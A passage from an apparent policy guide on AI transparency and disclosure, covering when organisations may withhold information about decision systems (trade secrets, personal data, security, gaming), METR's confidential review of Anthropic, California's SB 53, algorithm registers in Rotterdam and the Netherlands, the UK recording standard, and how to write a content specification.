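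Such an explanation wouldn't reveal a mistake in her data, but she has a separate right to see the data, including the credit profile the operator relied on. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the result in that profile, which was very different from the score it had sent her.

If a company still believes that a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

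A company therefore can't be the final judge of its own claim to secrecy. But the procedure is slow. In this dispute over an explanation about a phone contract, the Court gave its judgment more than five years after the agency first lost. A discloser can avoid most such disputes by writing an explanation that doesn't depend on the secret.

### Other people's personal data

Under the GDPR, a person's right to a copy of their data must not adversely affect the rights of others. The list of scores that the expert wanted for CK could have revealed to her how the agency rated other people. This justifies withholding the list from CK and the public, but not from the authority or a court, which can check whether her score fits the pattern.

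It also doesn't justify withholding overall statistics, unless the groups are very small. Suppose only three wheelchair users in a small city claimed housing benefit, and the city publishes that its system wrongly refused all three. Their neighbours could work out who they are. The city should combine small groups in the public table and give the detailed one to the equality regulator.

### Security

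Laws on access to government documents often make an exception for security. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, gives security as an example of a weighty objection to releasing documents under the Dutch Open Government Act. The GDPR also lets national laws restrict people's data rights to protect public security.

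Publishing some details of an AI system could help someone break into it, disable it or make it do something dangerous. If a chatbot has a flaw that lets outsiders read other people's conversations, its developer has good reason not to publish the method. But companies that use the chatbot need to know enough to protect their customers, and the regulator needs to know whether the developer is fixing the flaw. People whose conversations leaked need to know about the leak, but not how to exploit the flaw. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, there is usually little reason to keep it secret.

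### Cheating by the people a system assesses

The legal basis for withholding information because people might use it to cheat depends on who is withholding it. Public bodies can often use the exceptions for inspections or law enforcement methods in the Dutch act and the US Freedom of Information Act. A private company usually has no separate right to withhold information for this reason, so it has to rely on trade secrecy or show that no law requires the disclosure.

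The harm is that people get benefits they don't qualify for and the system becomes less accurate. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that a disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect substitute for what it is meant to measure.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
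3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more eligible.

They imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely disclose the requirement, because hardly anyone without that devotion would do so much. If it requires only ten hours in total, applicants can easily volunteer just to get the job. But that test would be poor even if it were kept secret, so the charity would do better to replace it than to hide it.

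There are exceptions. If only gang members use a certain hideout, the police can identify them very accurately by watching who goes in, but the method stops working once the gang finds out and moves.

When all four conditions hold, the discloser can reasonably withhold the information from the people it assesses, and therefore from the public, but an auditor, ombudsman or court can still see it. The city of Utrecht, for example, decided not to describe in detail how it finds property owners who break the rules, because those owners might switch to other methods. Bagchi accepts that such secrecy is sometimes justified, but adds that cities also use the argument as an excuse, without explaining how openness would make their checks less effective.

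### Why claims of secrecy need checking

Cofone and Strandburg explain that such excuses are likely because of a principal-agent problem. This arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, who can't easily see how well the agent is doing. They treat the public as the principal and the organisations that design or use decision systems as its agents. These agents include private lenders and employers, because the law gives them public responsibilities such as avoiding discrimination.

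Disclosure can lose these organisations money and expose them to lawsuits and embarrassment, while most of the benefits go to other people. We can therefore expect them to exaggerate the risks of cheating and copying. They can do this without lying, because a company naturally pays more attention to its own losses than to a stranger being wrongly refused.

The case for trade secrecy also depends on who paid for the system. If a city commissions one to its own design, the price already covers the vendor's development costs, so the vendor doesn't need secrecy to recover them. Secrecy is easier to defend for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers. Even then, it may last longer than it should, because a rival can't easily reconstruct a scoring system from decisions scattered among thousands of applicants, the way it could buy a machine and take it apart.

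Cofone and Strandburg propose testing these claims with a system's error profile, which gives the rates of wrongful approvals and refusals, overall and for each group. A claimant can learn nothing from it about how to cheat, and a rival can learn very little about how to build the system, so the discloser can publish it at low risk.

A system that is often wrong is hardly worth copying, and cheating can't make it much worse, so there is little reason to keep it secret. If one group suffers many more wrongful refusals, the organisation should have to justify the difference or disclose more. Overall accuracy can hide such a difference. COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool used by US courts, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often harmed Black defendants and benefited white ones. An organisation is also inconsistent, and so less convincing, if it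 tolerates many wrongful approvals but objects that disclosure would cause a few more.

They concede that cheating and copying can harm society. People waste effort on cheating, some get benefits they don't deserve, and organisations pay for extra checks. Copying can discourage investment in a good system. They even accept that a secret system that people could cheat is sometimes the best option, because one that is fair, accurate and impossible to cheat would be too difficult or expensive to build.

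The argument about incentives is a good reason to demand evidence for a claim of secrecy, but it doesn't prove a particular claim false, because a self-interested vendor may still be right. Cofone and Strandburg also go too far in treating a missing error profile as a sign of trouble in itself. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't measure its wrongful refusals directly. Comparing approval rates across groups, which Cofone and Strandburg offer as an alternative, would work better for lenders.

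If a claim of secrecy holds up, the discloser can often still provide part of the information. Cofone and Strandburg call these tailored disclosures:

- a general description of the method and its aims;
- the sources of the training data, and how well they represent the people the system assesses;
- statistics on results and errors;
- code without its sensitive parts;
- the system's intended uses, and how the organisation will monitor it.

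A general description can be too vague to reveal bias. For example, a hiring company can say its system follows a principle of fairness even if its training data heavily favours one group. Redacted code is mainly useful to specialists. A discloser can also release information in stages, giving more detail if the first stage reveals a problem.

### Whether to publish impact assessments

A city's impact assessment describes a system's purpose, legal basis, data and risks. Bagchi asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their assessments of systems that detect fraud or profile people by risk. Most cities missed the legal deadline, and Bagchi's report could cover only eleven systems from four cities. Bagchi recommends requiring cities to publish their assessments, and is not convinced that this would reveal sensitive information.

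The report contains little direct argument for this view, but it makes the useful point that a city which routinely publishes its assessments can remove sensitive passages in advance, instead of when a request arrives.

The documents themselves are better evidence. In the assessment of its property checks, Utrecht blacked out the legal basis on which the police process criminal data, which would probably not help a landlord avoid an inspection. Groningen, by contrast, released an edited evaluation of a system that looks for benefit recipients with too many assets. The evaluation still showed that the system had flagged only 24% of the cases in which the city changed or stopped a benefit.

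The best reply is that an assessment explains how a system works and where it is weak, so a complete copy of Utrecht's could have helped landlords evade the checks. Officials might also write less frankly about risks if they knew the public would read the assessment. The first objection justifies removing a few passages, but not withholding the purpose, the legal basis or the types of data. The second is harder to answer, because a frank assessment with few readers may protect claimants better than a bland public one. A city can reduce the problem by publishing the main findings and giving the full text to the data protection authority.

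### METR's access to Anthropic

Confidential access lets someone outside the organisation check a claim that the public can't. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked at how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier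 one.

The public could read these conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

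Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence about what speeds up its research is plausible, because competitors could learn a lot from it. That reason justifies withholding the evidence from competitors and the public, but not from an evaluator or regulator that can keep it confidential.

The reason would be less convincing for some differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A rival would gain almost nothing from that sentence, while a reader worried about the pace of AI research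 would want to know it. After reading the private version, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Confidential access adds two kinds of recipient. METR, as an intermediary, needs the full evidence. METR's readers need to know its conclusions, how confident it is in them, and what they can't check and why. Anthropic doesn't write for these readers directly, but its redactions affect what they learn.

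The terms of access matter as much as the access itself, so a discloser should settle in advance whether the intermediary may publish conclusions the discloser dislikes, report redactions, and judge whether they were justified. METR's role has varied on this last point. When it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in the public version. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which that report relied. Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed both reports would not know about this difference.

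Intermediaries also have their own interests, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, so it matters who funds them. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models. An evaluator that wants to work with a developer again may still be reluctant to embarrass it, so readers should know what each side provided.

### Redaction under California's SB 53

SB 53, the California law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents, lets them redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

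A developer would therefore have to do more than black out text and mark it "confidential." It could write, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers bypassed our filters, because the method still works." Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and could ask for it again once the filters were fixed. But the developer decides what to redact without anyone's approval, and readers can't check its reasons. The duty to keep the original partly makes up for this, since an investigator may be able to obtain it later.

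Under the law, developers also send incident reports to the state, and California's public records law doesn't entitle anyone else to see them.

### Choosing for each item and recipient

The analyst can now decide how to treat each item for each recipient who has a use for it:

1. If giving the item to this recipient would cause no specific harm under any of the four grounds, disclose it in full. Publish it if it concerns the system as a whole, and send it privately if it concerns one person.
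2. If it would cause such a harm, look for a summary that answers the recipient's question without causing it.
3. If no summary would do, give the full item in confidence to the recipient, or to an intermediary who can check it for them.
4. If that is impossible too, refuse and state the reason.

A discloser can't use this rule to avoid a legal minimum. If the law entitles someone to an explanation and the discloser believes giving it would reveal a secret, the authority or court has to decide, as in CK's case.

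Applied to the city's housing benefit system, the rule might give these results:

| Item | Recipient | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for getting the benefit | Everyone | Publish | Knowing them helps people qualify honestly |
| Facts the city recorded about a claim | The claimant | Send in full, privately | They are the claimant's own data |
| The vendor's formula | The claimant | Summary of what counted and what would have changed the result | The formula may be a trade secret and wouldn't help |
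| The vendor's formula | Data protection authority | Access in confidence | Its staff have a duty of secrecy |
| Error rates by group | Everyone | Publish, with small groups combined | Small groups could identify people |
| Which declarations the city never checks | Claimants and the public | Refuse, with a reason | People could lie in those declarations |
| Which declarations the city never checks | Municipal ombudsman | Access in confidence | Someone outside the city should judge whether the checks are fair |

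An organization that refuses to publish information should say what harm publication would cause, who has seen the information in confidence, and how to challenge the decision. For the unchecked declarations, the city could write: "We do not publish which declarations we check, because some people would use the list to avoid being caught. The municipal ombudsman has seen it and can investigate complaints about our checks." The city should also set a date to reconsider, since its reason will no longer apply if it starts checking every declaration.

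## Whose needs come first when one disclosure cannot serve everyone

Once a discloser has decided what to withhold and from whom, it may still have more to tell people than it can fit in one document or has the resources to prepare. For example, an auditor examining the system a city uses for housing benefit claims wants error rates by group, the sample size behind them and the software version. A claimant who has been refused wants the reason and the appeal deadline. If the city puts all of this into one ten-page document, the deadline may end up on page seven, and some claimants will miss it.

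Separate documents would solve that problem but not a shortage of staff time. Suppose the city can spend 300 staff hours on disclosures about the system. Checking enough decisions by hand to estimate error rates by group would take 250 hours, and rewriting the refusal letter, translating it and testing it on claimants would take 120. The city would be 70 hours short of doing both.

### Whom managers listen to

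Management scholars have a standard model of how organisations handle competing claims. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published it in 1997, in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. Salience is the priority that managers give to a stakeholder's claims. The model predicts it from three attributes that managers see in the stakeholder:

- power, the ability to impose its will on the organisation through force, money or reputation;
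- legitimacy, a general view that what it does or asks for is proper;
- urgency, which a claim has if it is both important to the stakeholder and sensitive to delay.

The possible combinations give seven classes of stakeholder. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Attributes | In the benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A dismissed engineer who could damage the system but hasn't tried |
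| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A university researcher who would like to study it |
| Demanding | Urgency | A resident who complains daily about a system the city doesn't use |
| Dominant | Power and legitimacy | The city council |
| Dangerous | Power and urgency | A hacker who wants a ransom for stolen claim files |
| Dependent | Legitimacy and urgency | Refused claimants |
| Definitive | All three | A regulator with an open investigation |

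According to the model, managers give most attention to stakeholders with all three attributes and least to those with only one. Refused claimants have a legitimate claim and a deadline but little power over the city, so they rank below the regulator. They also rank equal to the hacker, which is a good reason not to treat the model as moral advice.

The model was meant to describe whom managers heed, and when Agle, Mitchell and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld surveyed the chief executives of 80 large American companies, the answers broadly supported it. Bell and colleagues, who proposed starting with stakeholders, were writing about whom a discloser ought to serve when they suggested that the needs of affected people may deserve more weight. Both can be right, in which case a city that follows its instincts will tend to neglect the people it has most reason to help.

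A regulator can demand the error rates even if the city doesn't publish them, but a claimant usually gets only what the city chooses to send. So when the city decides what to prepare first, a recipient's power to demand information is a reason to give that recipient lower priority, as long as the city keeps the records the regulator might ask for.

Stakeholders can gain attributes they lack. Mitchell and colleagues' example of dependent stakeholders is the residents and wildlife harmed by the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, who had to rely on Alaska's government and the courts to press their claims. Benefit claimants in Rotterdam found allies in a similar way. The city's Court of Auditors (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), an independent body that reports to the council, examined an algorithm for detecting improper benefit payments. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* (2021), warned of biased results,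 for example if the algorithm used poor literacy as a stand-in for something else.

The report came out on a Thursday. The next day two members of parliament asked the government about it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021). By Monday the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) had written to the city council, asking it to stop profiling residents until it knew whether the practice was lawful. The local government news site Gemeente.nu reports that the city immediately stopped using the algorithm.

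The claimants' interests came first in this case, but claimants were not the report's readers. So a discloser who agrees with Bell and colleagues about whose interests matter most still has to decide whether to write for those people or for someone who will act for them.

### Rotterdam's register

Rotterdam had not decided whose needs its public algorithm register should put first when its auditors published their second report, *Kleur bekennen* (roughly, "showing your colours"), in May 2024. According to de Troya and colleagues, the report concluded that it was not clear whom the city intended the register to inform. *The map is not the territory*, a 2025 workshop paper, adds that auditors and academics found the register both too technical and not technical enough, so it satisfied no particular audience.

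This is likely when a discloser chooses a middle level of detail. An entry that names a "business rule engine" will put off a claimant, and an auditor can't learn from it which rules the engine applies. Simplifying it slightly would remove more of the information the auditor needs and still leave it too difficult for the claimant.

The register was also incomplete. According to Gemeente.nu, it listed 20 algorithms in the September after the report, but the auditors had identified more than 60 potentially risky ones. The city had not yet kept a promise to involve residents in developing algorithms, and it told them little about the ones it used.

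The auditors' main complaint was that ethical risks call for political judgement, which the city had left to its officials, and they used the title to demand that politicians take a position. The same argument applies to the choice of the register's audience. Whether to spend public money on informing claimants or watchdogs depends partly on what the city owes each of them, and an official who maintains a web page has no mandate to decide that.

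Rotterdam had some warning in November 2022, when its algorithm advisory board, a group of academics, gave the city advice on the register. The board told the city to work out what it meant by "explainability", since this could depend on who needed the explanation. It also wanted citizens to have a clearer role. The advice appears in the board's annual report, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024).

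After the second audit, Rotterdam prepared a framework of political values for its algorithms and explained it to councillors in April 2025 (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). Another framework, from October 2025, commits the city to publishing all its documents on governing algorithms. The city says it will put them in a knowledge base run by the association of Dutch municipalities. This will help councillors and researchers, but few benefit claimants will look there.

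A Dutch study shows how professionals can crowd out citizens unintentionally. In 2023 the Dutch interior ministry commissioned research on people who used, or might use, the national algorithm register. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) draws on a researcher's 43 interviews with 50 people from nine groups. Eight interviews were with regulators, eight with specialists and academics, and four with citizens. The only relevant difference found between the groups was between what citizens wanted and what professionals wanted.

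The project team then ranked possible improvements first by how often people had mentioned them, which gives most weight to whichever group the researcher interviewed most. A problem that came up in all four interviews with citizens would have ranked below one that came up in a quarter of the other interviews. The team also used earlier conversations with citizens in two libraries, and the professionals gave some of their views as citizens, but it would still have been better to rank each group's problems separately.

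### Write for intermediaries?

Some critics, including the Rotterdam auditors and Esther Nieuwenhuizen in *Algorithm Registers* (2025), propose writing registers for intermediaries instead of citizens. De Troya and colleagues summarise the critics' argument that oversight bodies and watchdogs are better able than citizens to understand a meaningful disclosure and use it to hold the discloser to account.

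The events of 2021 partly support the proposal. Auditors found a bias that an individual claimant could hardly have seen, because it would appear only when somebody compared many cases. But they found it by investigating the city, and a register entry would not have given them the same access. The case is therefore better evidence for giving watchdogs powers and confidential access than for making public registers more technical.

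The proposal also assumes that capable intermediaries exist. They do in the Netherlands, but the data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) warns that local audit offices, ombudsmen and the media have limited capacity and expertise. Smaller towns and poorer countries may have no equivalent of Rotterdam's auditors.

Funding is as much of a problem. Rotterdam's advisory board is about as expert a reader as a city could hope for. Between August 2022 and the end of 2023, it held four regular meetings and produced 42 recommendations, and its members received €11,907.66 in total for this work. They said they had time for only minimal preparation, and they wanted the city to make clear that they were not a supervisory body. If the city had published a hundred pages of technical detail, the members probably would not have been paid to read them.

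A register that fully meets intermediaries' needs could still leave them short of cases, because they may not reach the people affected. An ombudsman usually learns about a wrongful refusal only when the claimant complains. ICTU's respondents pointed out that people with a problem often know which organisation caused it but not the name of the algorithm.

Intermediaries also differ from one another. In the Avola study, the ombudsman's staff were less interested in how the system worked than civil society staff were. Anyone who decides to write a disclosure for intermediaries therefore still has to decide which ones.

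An incomplete register is especially bad for watchdogs, because a journalist who wants to know how often the government profiles people needs every entry, while a claimant needs only one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that 70 organisations had used or were using 433 AI systems, and that only 5% were in the national register. That figure is less alarming because many of the systems were still experiments. The campaigners Open State and The Green Land (2024) calculated that ministries had supplied just 4% of the register's entries. The register has grown a good deal since then. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026. For many watchdogs, another few hundred entries would be more useful than extra detail in the existing ones.

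### Or keep the user at the centre?

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) state the opposing view most clearly in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, a survey of research on AI transparency. They argue that transparency should let people decide for themselves whether to trust a system, and that the information they receive should meet three conditions. It should be user-appropriate, meaning that the person can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should be user-centred, meaning that it helps explain what the person has seen the system do. It should also be honest, meaning that it is true, as full as necessary and not intended to deceive.

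This suits decisions that nobody else can make, such as a claimant's decision whether to appeal. Meijen and Gujela, who studied public registers and talked to public servants, also emphasise citizens' experience and access for non-experts.

The word "user" is misleading for a benefits system, though, because caseworkers use the system but the results affect claimants. A discloser who took the word literally could satisfy the first two conditions for caseworkers and give claimants nothing. Mei and colleagues include other stakeholders in their ideal, so the sensible reading is that each recipient should get information they can use.

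On that reading, Mei and colleagues are closer to the supporters of intermediaries than the slogans suggest. They accept that different groups need different explanations, and that too much information can overload people and lower their trust. A full technical file, for example, suits an auditor.

The main difficulty is that claimants can rarely check whether a disclosure is honest. Mei and colleagues give an example from explainable AI, where charts of the features that influenced a model can help experts find faults but could persuade other people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A claimant who reads "your income was the main factor" can't tell whether it was, so someone with access to the system has to test such statements on a sample of cases.

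Each approach depends on the other, because claimants need intermediaries to verify what the city tells them, and intermediaries need informed claimants to bring them cases. The city still has to work out how to inform both groups without making either read a document written for the other.

### Layered disclosure and the UK standard

A layered disclosure gives different recipients different levels of detail. ICTU's respondents suggested it for the Dutch register, with basic, in-depth and technical information on each algorithm. The UK built it into its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard.

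The UK's two tiers came from research with the public. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, hired the research firm BritainThinks to find out what people wanted to know about algorithms in the public sector. Over three weeks, 36 members of the public discussed examples from policing, parking and recruitment. The participants put a description of the algorithm, its purpose and a way to ask questions in the first tier, and details such as the data, the risks and the role of human staff in the second. They did not expect most people to read the second tier, but they wanted it available so that experts and journalists could examine it for everyone else.

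The standard follows this division fairly closely:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | The general public | Specialists and others who want detail |
| Contents | The tool's name, a short plain description, a contact | Who is responsible, why they chose the tool, how it fits into decisions, technical specification, data, risks and assessments |

When researchers asked 36 members of the public to discuss hypothetical cases, the participants wanted some information for themselves and some for intermediaries who would check it. Hypothetical discussions among so few people can't settle what a refused claimant needs, but they suggest that the public would not make the choice between citizens and intermediaries that the two camps have set up.

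Participants also expected the first tier to reach people before or when they encountered an algorithm. But the standard puts both tiers in an online record, which a claimant has to know about and search for. A department that wants to reach claimants has to copy the first tier into its letters and forms.

Uptake was slow while the standard was voluntary and improved after the government made it mandatory for central departments. In April 2026 the OECD counted 125 UK records, while the Dutch register had 1,421 descriptions. Comparing the two totals is unfair to the UK because the Dutch register includes many municipalities, whereas the British requirement covers central government. Neither count measures whether anyone reads the entries or whether they help claimants.

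Splitting a disclosure into layers can mislead people who read only the first. Suppose the first layer of the city's entry reads "A caseworker makes every decision", while the second reveals that caseworkers follow the system's score in 97% of cases. Both statements are true, but readers who stop after the first will underestimate the system's influence. A good rule is that nothing in a lower layer should overturn what a reasonable person would conclude from the layer above.

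Disclosers should sort items by who needs them rather than by how technical they look. The income figure the system used for one claimant belongs at the top of that claimant's letter, even if it sounds like a detail for specialists. The city's mission for digital services is easy to understand, but no claimant needs it to appeal.

Layers don't add staff hours, so the city still has 300 hours for 370 hours of work. If it serves its recipients in order of rank, it could spend 250 hours on error rates and have too little time left to finish the letter. It should instead compare what would be lost by cutting each task. If checking time is proportional to the number of cases, the city can do the letter in full and check 72% as many cases in the remaining 180 hours. The margin of error on its estimates would then be about 18% wider, which most auditors could accept. An untested or untranslated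 letter could deprive some claimants of their appeal.

The result would be different if nobody had ever checked the system for bias and only the larger sample could reveal it. A fault that affects thousands of claimants may matter more to them than a better letter, even though they will never read the statistics. Giving priority to affected people means considering all the ways the disclosure affects them, including through what other readers do with it.

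### The case that mandated disclosure fails

Some critics think this whole effort is mostly wasted. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make this case against the common legal requirement that organisations inform people who face complex and unfamiliar decisions, such as taking out a mortgage or agreeing to surgery.

For mandated disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, disclosers must supply it properly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and use it well. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps nearly always fails. Many people read poorly or struggle with numbers, and many would rather not study a decision at all. Even for good readers, each disclosure is too long and there are too many of them, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the quantity problem. A patient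 could manage one privacy notice, for example, but not the hundreds that arrive in a year.

They don't think simpler wording will make the technique work, because the subjects are complicated and a short version must leave out things that matter. They say lawmakers keep using it because it looks cheap and few people oppose it. It can do harm by replacing rules that would protect people better. They think people usually want advice rather than data.

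Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Clearer prose in the agreement could hardly have helped those who never opened it.

Disclosers shouldn't rely on the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, which supporters of disclosure often cite as their main success story, to show that clear information makes people safer. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the hospital data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced food poisoning. A salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades began seems to explain the apparent improvement.

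A stronger reply comes from the legal scholar Richard Craswell, who objected in 2013 that critics often judge disclosures by the wrong standard. Some disclosures are meant to improve readers' choices, while others are meant to give the discloser a reason to behave better and can succeed with very few readers. This fits Nieuwenhuizen's finding, as de Troya and colleagues describe it, that registers can have a "disciplinary effect" because officials who fill them in have to take stock of their algorithms and consider the risks. That benefit remains even if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about readers, but it can't justify writing a register in plain language for citizens who never visit it.

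The critique is also stronger for some AI disclosures than for others. People see a label announcing that a website uses AI much as they see a licence agreement, while they are trying to do something else, and they seldom lose anything by ignoring it. Before long the label will be on so many websites that nobody notices it. Someone who receives a refusal letter, however, has just lost money they need for rent and has a few weeks to respond, so they have a strong reason to read it. They need a few facts about their own case, not an explanation of how machine learning works.

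Refused claimants have a strong reason to read the letter, but people under financial stress may put it in a drawer unread. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point about accumulation also applies, since claimants already get a lot of official post. The city should therefore put the information about its AI system in the refusal letter, where it competes with less other information, and remove something of lower value to make room. It can send the new letter to half of refused claimants for six months and the old one to the rest, then compare how many wrongful refusals each group gets overturned. If there is no difference, the staff hours would be better used having a second caseworker review refusals before they go out.

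## Writing the content specification, with a worked example

The content specification tells designers what a disclosure must contain. It is a table with eight columns and one row per item. The example here is one item that the city could send to a claimant whose application for housing benefit it has refused.

| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who gets the item | A refused claimant |
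| Purpose | What they intend to do with it | Decide whether to appeal |
| Question | What they need answered | Did the city use the right income? |
| Item | The information that answers the question | The income the city recorded, and where the figure came from |
| Legal basis | The law that requires the item, or "voluntary" | GDPR, Article 15, if the claimant asks; otherwise voluntary |
| Limit | What the discloser must or may leave out | The partner's income |
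| Form of access | Published, sent, on request or in confidence | Sent with the refusal letter |
| Test | How the discloser will find out whether the item meets the need | In a trial, eight in ten claimants notice a wrong figure |

Filling in the columns in this order works best. Almost any fact answers some question, so an analyst who starts with the item can justify including whatever the organisation has on file. If two recipients need the same item, each gets a separate row, because the recipients may need different amounts of detail or get the item by different routes.

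If possible, the last column should describe a task with a right answer. The four tests that Cobbe and colleagues proposed (relevance, accuracy, proportion and comprehensibility) are too general to enter as they stand, so the analyst has to turn "comprehensible", for example, into a task like the trial with the wrong figure.

Two rules decide which rows stay in the table:

1. Cut an item that has no recipient and purpose, unless the law requires it.
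2. If a need has no item, record it as unmet and give the reason.

The first rule keeps the disclosure short by excluding items that nobody needs. For example, a city's web page might name the brand of database behind its system because the vendor's brochure did, but the analyst would find nobody to enter as the recipient. If the law requires an item that nobody seems to need, the analyst keeps it and writes "legal minimum" under purpose, so that the designer knows to put it after the items people will use. The analyst can also enter respect for the person affected or deterring bad conduct by the discloser as a purpose, but should name the person or the conduct, because otherwise these purposes could justify including any item.

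Without the second rule, the table would list only the needs the organisation found easy to meet, and nobody could later tell whether a missing need was overlooked or left out deliberately. The reason also shows what to do next. If a legal limit prevents disclosure, the discloser can look for an intermediary who is allowed to see the item in confidence. If nobody has the data, somebody could start collecting it.

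### Templates that already name recipients

Some published templates fill in part of this table in advance. The most detailed is the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Each item has three boxes, one each for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems). A cross in a box means the item is for that recipient.

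The form often gives recipients the same fact at different levels of precision. The AI Office gets a model's number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. For the size of the training data, the AI Office gets two significant figures, national authorities get one, and downstream providers get nothing. Only downstream providers get the hardware and software requirements, because they have to run the model. Varying the precision is a good way to handle a legal limit, because a less precise figure often serves the recipient just as well and reveals less to a competitor.

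The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out how each audience gets its information. Providers give downstream companies their items without being asked, but give the authorities theirs only on request. They also have to publish contact details, and normally have 14 days to answer a downstream company that needs to know more about the model's capabilities and limitations. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must meet the same legal duties in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the office prefers to start with informal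 "technical compliance dialogues".

The form has no column for the recipient's intended use, so the hospital that wants a chatbot for patients gets the same items as a company building a game. The description of how the provider looked for bias in the training data goes only to the authorities. The hospital can request that description under the 14-day rule, along with the performance figures that the form also lacks, but only if it knows it needs them. Stakeholder analysis therefore helps the hospital as a recipient, before it becomes a discloser itself.

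IEEE 7001, the engineering standard that Schor and colleagues tested on designers, has separate transparency scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Partway up the users' scale, a system can explain what it has just done, and one level higher it can answer questions about what it would do in another situation. The organisation has to decide which level each group needs, and Schor and colleagues' interviewees often doubted that a given level suited its scenario. The groups fit a robot or a self-driving car better than a benefits system. A claimant whom a caseworker scores with the system isn't a user, and would get too little information as a bystander.

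ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, is closer to a vocabulary. Its items cover a system's context, the system itself, its models and its data. A buyer and a vendor can use it to make sure they mean the same thing by an item in a contract.

| Template | What it fixes | What it leaves to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Three recipients, the items for each, the precision and the form of access | Purposes, questions, tests, and everyone else who needs to know |
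| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, and what each level of transparency consists of | The level each group needs, the legal basis and limits |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | The names and meanings of items, and the objectives they relate to | Who gets which item, how, and whether it works |

An organisation that provides a general-purpose model should fill in the form. Others can use the ISO taxonomy to check a finished specification for missing items. None of the three can replace the test column. For example, an assessor can use IEEE 7001 to check that a system has a button for explanations, but this check doesn't show whether the person who presses it learns what they need.

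### The Portuguese system

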